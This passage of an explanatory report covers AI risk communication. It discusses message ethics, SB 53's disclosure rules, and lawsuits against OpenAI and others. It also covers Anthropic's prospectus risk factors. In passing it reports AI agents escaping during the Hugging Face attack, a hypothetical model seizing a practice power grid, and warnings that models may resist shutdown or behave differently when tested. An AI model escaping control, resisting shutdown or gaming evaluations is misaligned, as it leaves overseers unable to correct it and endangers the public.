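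The researchers should use several wordings of each claim, so that the result doesn't depend on one clumsy sentence. They should also test whether people understood the figures, offer them a chance to write to a representative, and question them again after two months. Two more groups could read the same warning, one with a company leader's opinion as support and the other with a real incident. Comparing these groups would test Engagious's finding without the other changes to the script.

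### Choosing messages by their effect

Whether campaigners should use the most effective message is an ethical question that experiments can't settle. Trippenbach and colleagues recommend campaigning on everyday concerns such as jobs and children, partly to create demand for measures against AI's broader risks, which they say include extinction. A parent might then sign a petition about chatbots without realising that its organisers mainly want to stop superintelligence. The objection to this approach is that the organisers would be using the parent's worry to get support for a different goal.

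The National Research Council warns that persuasion disguised as information can cause resentment and mistrust if people notice it, although it works best when they don't. García Martínez similarly advises from experience that a campaigner who changes the message to please one party will lose people's trust when they compare what they were told. Changing the message might also lead to the wrong law, since rules about children's chatbots would do little to stop a model from breaking into a hospital's computers.

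A message can mislead even when every figure in it is right. *A Taxonomy of Non-honesty in Public Health Communication* lists practices such as giving relative instead of absolute risks, and upper bounds instead of central estimates. The tester could truthfully write that AI raises the hospital's risk of a shutdown by 20 per cent, and that the risk could be as high as one in 20. Both statements are more alarming than her actual view that AI raises the risk from about one in 60 to about one in 50.

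The reply is that every speaker has to choose what to say, and an accurate message that nobody reads doesn't inform anyone. Job losses and harm to children are also serious concerns in their own right. In a public debate, listeners expect campaigners to argue for a side and can compare their arguments with their opponents'.

This reply works when a campaigner chooses among accurate messages about the harm the proposed law addresses. It doesn't justify using one harm to win support for a law without disclosing that the law addresses a different one. A reasonable rule is to discard any message that is inaccurate or irrelevant to the decision, then pick the most effective one left. Campaigners could also ask themselves whether they would be happy for the audience to know why they chose that message.

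Being honest about uncertainty may harm public trust less than campaigners fear. *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence*, whose title gives its main finding, sets out five rules from Blastland and colleagues, which advise speakers to inform rather than persuade, offer balance but not false balance, disclose uncertainty, state the quality of the evidence and pre-empt misinformation. *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, a randomised trial of announcements about COVID-19 vaccines, found that sounding certain can help at first but do damage later if the certainty was unwarranted. Announcing a firm date for powerful AI carries the same risk.

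The National Research Council holds government officials to a stricter standard than campaigners because officials hold a public trust. In 1976, a federal energy agency distributed 78,000 pamphlets defending the safety of nuclear power during a California referendum campaign on the issue. Congress was outraged, and the agency lost credibility. The Council concluded that officials may try to influence citizens' beliefs only when a legitimate public process has found that this serves an important purpose. President Trump's order to call AI "Super Intelligence", reportedly meant to improve public opinion of the technology, went through no such process in Congress.

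## Legal duties and liability for what is said

Campaigners answer mainly to their audiences for what they say, but a company that builds powerful AI may also have to answer in court. Different laws apply depending on whether the company exaggerates what its product can do, plays down a danger, or admits the danger and carries on. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers to publish certain statements about risk and forbids misleading ones.

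### What SB 53 makes developers publish

The heaviest duties fall on large frontier developers, which are companies above the law's thresholds for both training compute and revenue. Each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* lists ten topics the framework must cover, including how the company decides whether a model has capabilities that could pose such a risk, which safeguards it applies, and how it uses outside assessors. The law doesn't set the thresholds for those capabilities or the strength of the safeguards, so a company could choose lax ones. But the law requires the company to follow the framework it publishes. If the company makes a material change to the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days.

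A frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases each new or substantially modified model. If the developer's revenue is below the threshold, the report contains only the company's website, a way to contact it, and the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions, none of which is a claim about risk. A large developer must add summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the role of outside evaluators, and anything else it did to follow its framework.

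The statute's list of what the report must contain mentions neither capabilities nor limitations, although the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) describes the report as a summary of the model's capabilities, limitations and safety assessments. Under the statute, a company can therefore comply without publishing any benchmark scores, and has to discuss what its model can do only where that bears on catastrophic risk.

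Companies don't have to publish a transparency report for a model they never release, though such a model can still do damage, as the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack did. For these models, large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set. The public can't read these summaries, because the act, which AGORA reproduces in full, exempts them from the state's public records law. Companies may redact their published documents to protect trade secrets or security, but they must generally describe what they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

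Outsiders can't check the confidential summaries, so they rely heavily on the staff who work on these risks to report problems. The act forbids developers from retaliating against these staff for reporting, with reasonable cause, a violation or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk.

### The ban on misleading statements

SB 53 forbids a frontier developer to say anything "materially false or misleading" about the catastrophic risk that its frontier models pose, or about how it manages that risk. A large developer also may not mislead people about whether it follows its framework. The ban covers statements made outside official documents, such as in interviews and blog posts. It exempts statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances.

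The ban is narrower than it sounds because it uses the statutory definition of "catastrophic risk." If the developer of the tester's model falsely assured the hospital that no gang could use the model against it, the assurance would probably not break SB 53, since an attack that people direct step by step falls outside that definition. The fines are also modest. The maximum is $1 million per violation, which a company with yearly revenue of $50 billion brings in in under eleven minutes. Only the attorney general can seek the fines, and only large developers have to pay them.

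An invented case shows how the ban might work. A large developer finds that its new model, without human direction, seized control of a practice power grid in eight of twenty attempts. Its filters stop most but not all such attempts. The chief executive then tells a TV interviewer, "Our model poses no catastrophic risk." Her statement is about catastrophic risk in the legal sense, because an attack that wrecked a real grid's transformers could do more than $1 billion of damage. It is also misleading, and whether the exception protects her depends on what she knew.

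| What the chief executive knew | Good faith? | Reasonable? | Probable result |
|---|---|---|---|
| She had read the test results | No | No | Violation |
| Nobody had run any tests, but she sincerely thought the model too weak | Yes | No | Violation |
| Competent tests had found nothing, and a hidden fault in them came to light later | Yes | Yes | No violation |

Now suppose she wants a law that would burden smaller rivals. She tells a legislative committee, "There is a one-in-four chance that our new model will wreck a city's power grid within a year." Her own forecasters put the chance at one in 5,000, and she has no other evidence. The wording of the ban doesn't distinguish between understating and overstating a risk, so this statement should break it too. Proving a violation would be harder, because the attorney general would need internal estimates or messages showing what she believed.

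An executive who says only that AI could wreck power grids is probably outside SB 53's ban, because the statement isn't about her company's models. Many of the best-known warnings are also about AI in general. Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* reports that Amodei gave a 25 per cent chance that AI would go "really, really badly", meaning outcomes such as existential threats, severe misuse or the destabilising of society. Bloomberg Law's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reports that critics have accused Anthropic of "doom marketing". Even if they were right, SB 53 would rarely help them, because it most restricts specific claims about a company's own models, which are also the claims that readers can best check.

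### Whether the ban rewards silence

Critics of the ban object that a cautious company will say as little as it can about catastrophic risk if any statement might later look misleading. Its lawyers may tell executives to avoid the subject in interviews. The public would then lose candid opinions from the people who know the models best, particularly dissenting ones, which are the easiest to portray as misleading.

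One reply is that a large developer can't stay silent, because it has to publish its framework and summarise its risk assessments. The ban makes those documents more trustworthy. The good-faith exception protects an executive who gives an honest estimate and can explain where it came from.

This reply is convincing for formal documents but weaker for interviews and blog posts, which are voluntary. A company can meet its duties with a dry summary and say nothing else. The act doesn't require smaller frontier developers to publish risk assessments, though it doesn't fine them for misleading statements either. The ban hasn't silenced everyone, since Amodei, Altman and Brockman all published stark warnings in November 2026, but nobody outside the companies knows how many warnings the lawyers cut.

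### The first year, and rules elsewhere

No fine under SB 53 seems to have become public by early December 2026. The state was slow to set up its official reporting system. Early in the year, Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead* noted that the Office of Emergency Services hadn't yet released it and was taking reports through contact details on its website. In September, La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act* still gave the original act's compute and revenue thresholds.

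The larger threat to SB 53 comes from the federal government, because the act does not apply where federal law overrides it. President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 to discourage state regulation of AI. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) quotes the act's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, calling it "absurd" for the federal government to do nothing about AI while telling states to do the same.

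New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, resembles SB 53. It requires large developers to publish their safety protocols. The state's attorney general can sue over false statements and seek fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

The European rules focus more on what companies tell the regulator. Signatories to the EU's Code of Practice send their safety frameworks and model reports to the Commission's AI Office, and publish summaries when needed to assess or reduce systemic risk. Under the AI Act, a company that gives the Commission incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in answer to a formal request can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion.

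### Overstated ability

A company that exaggerates what its product can do is more likely to break ordinary consumer law than SB 53. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the American ban on deceptive business practices, expects sellers to have evidence for their factual claims. In 2025 it took action against Workado, which had advertised a tool for detecting AI-written text as 98 per cent accurate. According to the FTC, independent testing found that the tool was right only 53 per cent of the time on general-purpose text, little better than chance. The FTC alleged that the company had trained or fine-tuned the model to classify academic writing only. Workado settled and agreed not to make such claims without reliable evidence.

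This was a failure of external validity, because a result for one kind of text didn't carry over to another. The same problem would arise if the developer of the tester's model cited its success in getting into eleven practice networks to advertise that it could test any hospital's defences.

Exaggerating to investors can break securities law. In 2024 the investment adviser Delphia paid $225,000 to settle Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) charges that it had falsely claimed to use AI on its clients' data. Delphia neither admitted nor denied the charges.

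American law is more lenient towards vague boasts, which lawyers call puffery, than towards testable claims such as Workado's "98 per cent accurate", on the theory that no sensible buyer relies on puffery. A court might well treat OpenAI's line about putting "expert-level intelligence in everyone's hands" as puffery, although it probably impressed more people than Workado's figure did.

### Overstated safety

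On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of eight states sued OpenAI. The Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'* reports that each state filed in its own courts and the attorneys general come from both parties. They allege that OpenAI broke consumer protection laws by telling the public that ChatGPT was safe while it reinforced users' delusions, helped people plan violence and coached some users, including teenagers, to harm themselves. Some also allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe for children under 13.

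The states want fines and, according to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026), court orders against misleading safety claims. They also want to bar OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can show that the models are aligned with human values, a demand that goes well beyond correcting misleading claims.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that "no system can be perfect". He pointed to parental controls, break reminders and age-based protections, and said the company would work with states on industry-wide policies. No court has yet decided whether the allegations are true.

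The cases may depend partly on what "safe" meant to the people who heard it. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users will have some terrible conversations even if it is safer than the alternatives, so a few tragedies alone wouldn't prove that the word was deceptive. The states have a stronger argument if the company knew of a pattern of such conversations and didn't disclose it. The Tribune's *Eight US states sue OpenAI over ChatGPT safety* quotes the Arkansas complaint, which alleges that OpenAI's leaders "publicly acknowledged the risks" and that its employees repeatedly raised concerns. On this account, the company's warnings help show that its reassurances were dishonest.

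Florida sued OpenAI in June, and its attorney general is also trying to hold Altman personally liable. In September the state asked the judge to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. That motion was still pending in mid-November.

California's own suit, filed on 16 November, is about the Hugging Face attack. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* says the suit alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs that its agents were escaping, after assuring the public that it tested them under strict controls and constant oversight. Attorney General Rob Bonta noted that OpenAI had been warning about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. He called the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026).

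IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that the suit's two claims rest on California's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, both much older than SB 53. The state is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation of the competition law, so 400 violations would match the largest single fine under SB 53. But the competition law doesn't require Bonta to show that a false statement was about catastrophic risk, and he is also asking the court to make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged misconduct.

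Pusateri said the suit appeared to single out OpenAI over a problem "identified by every major AI lab". In a reply quoted in Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he added that the company had published technical and independent reports on the attack and strengthened its safeguards.

### Risk factors in Anthropic's prospectus

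Companies that sell shares to the American public must describe what could go wrong with the investment, and shareholders can sue if the prospectus misleads them or leaves out a material risk. Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October 2026. According to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, 93 of its 335 pages are risk factors, compared with 38 of more than 250 for SpaceX.

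Anthropic told investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that its models might resist being shut down. The passages quoted in the press give no probabilities for these outcomes. Many of the warnings end with some version of "could adversely affect our business", because a prospectus is about harm to shareholders. A disaster caused by a competitor's model matters in a prospectus partly because it might lead to regulation and a public backlash.

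Amodei's public statements are much more specific. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he estimates the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 per cent. His September warning about hijacked computers gave a timeframe of six to twelve months. These statements don't contradict the prospectus, since "could" is true of any probability above zero, but someone who read only the prospectus wouldn't learn that the chief executive considers disaster that likely.

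Commentators disagree about whether the prospectus was unusually frank. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, told CBS News in *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that "this is not an ordinary technology risk". In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi complains that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and plays down the danger "quite a lot". Both can be right, because the language is strong for a prospectus but milder than Amodei's usual language.

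The complaint about the passive voice concerns substance as well as style. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans* gives the wording, in which concerns about catastrophic or existential risk have been raised "both within our organization" and by outsiders. This says only that people raised concerns, which would be true even if the concerns were baseless, so it commits Anthropic to very little.

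The State of AI argues that Anthropic's prospectus deserves more attention than its earlier warnings, because a company is legally liable for what it says in a prospectus, while the earlier warnings were easy to make and good for the brand. But a company has more to fear legally from omitting a real danger than from listing an unlikely one, so a risk's inclusion in the prospectus is weak evidence that it is probable. thezvi also points out that Anthropic's shares and bonds would perform identically if humanity went extinct, which makes extinction an odd risk to disclose to investors.

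Admissions about present problems are more informative than warnings about the future. In a draft that Reuters reviewed, described in Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*, Anthropic wrote that its models' possible awareness of being tested creates "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". A company has little commercial reason to exaggerate a weakness in its own testing, so anyone who relies on Anthropic's safety results should take that admission more seriously than its warnings about extinction.

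### Admitted danger as evidence

Anthropic also warned in the prospectus that a catastrophic AI incident might be too large for any single insurer, or perhaps even the whole insurance industry, to cover. Athrappully (2026), in *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone*, reports that a similar warning, from a filing of 10 November, appeared in a lawsuit two days later. Such warnings help to protect Anthropic from its shareholders, but people who want to stop its work used this one as evidence.

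Public Citizen and three other nonprofits brought that suit in San Francisco against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division. They want an order barring the companies from developing or deploying anything more capable than their current best models. Like Bonta, they rely on the Unfair Competition Law and allege a public nuisance. They also cite a California law that prevents a developer from arguing in its defense that its AI caused the harm autonomously.

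Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* lists some of the company leaders' public warnings, including Amodei's one-in-four estimate and Elon Musk's 2023 remark that AI could lead to "civilization destruction". Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reports that Meta declined to comment on the suit and that the other companies did not immediately respond.

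The warnings are good evidence that the leaders who gave them knew about the danger, so their companies would find it hard to argue that nobody could have foreseen a disaster. They are much weaker evidence that any particular model will cause one. Amodei's estimate covers the future of AI as a whole and includes no separate figure for Claude. A court may also hesitate to treat his opinion as an admission by Meta.

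The nonprofits must also show that they lost money or property, because the Unfair Competition Law requires this of private plaintiffs. They argue that they did, because they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the dangers of AI. If the judge rejects that argument, the claim under that law could fail without any ruling on whether the companies' models are dangerous.

This use of warnings probably gives executives a stronger reason to stay silent than SB 53 does. The good-faith exception protects an honest warning from the state's fines, but a plaintiff can still quote it in another case, and a sincere warning is better evidence of what a company knew than an exaggerated one. Yet a company that knew of a danger and stayed silent could face the accusation that the states are now making against OpenAI.
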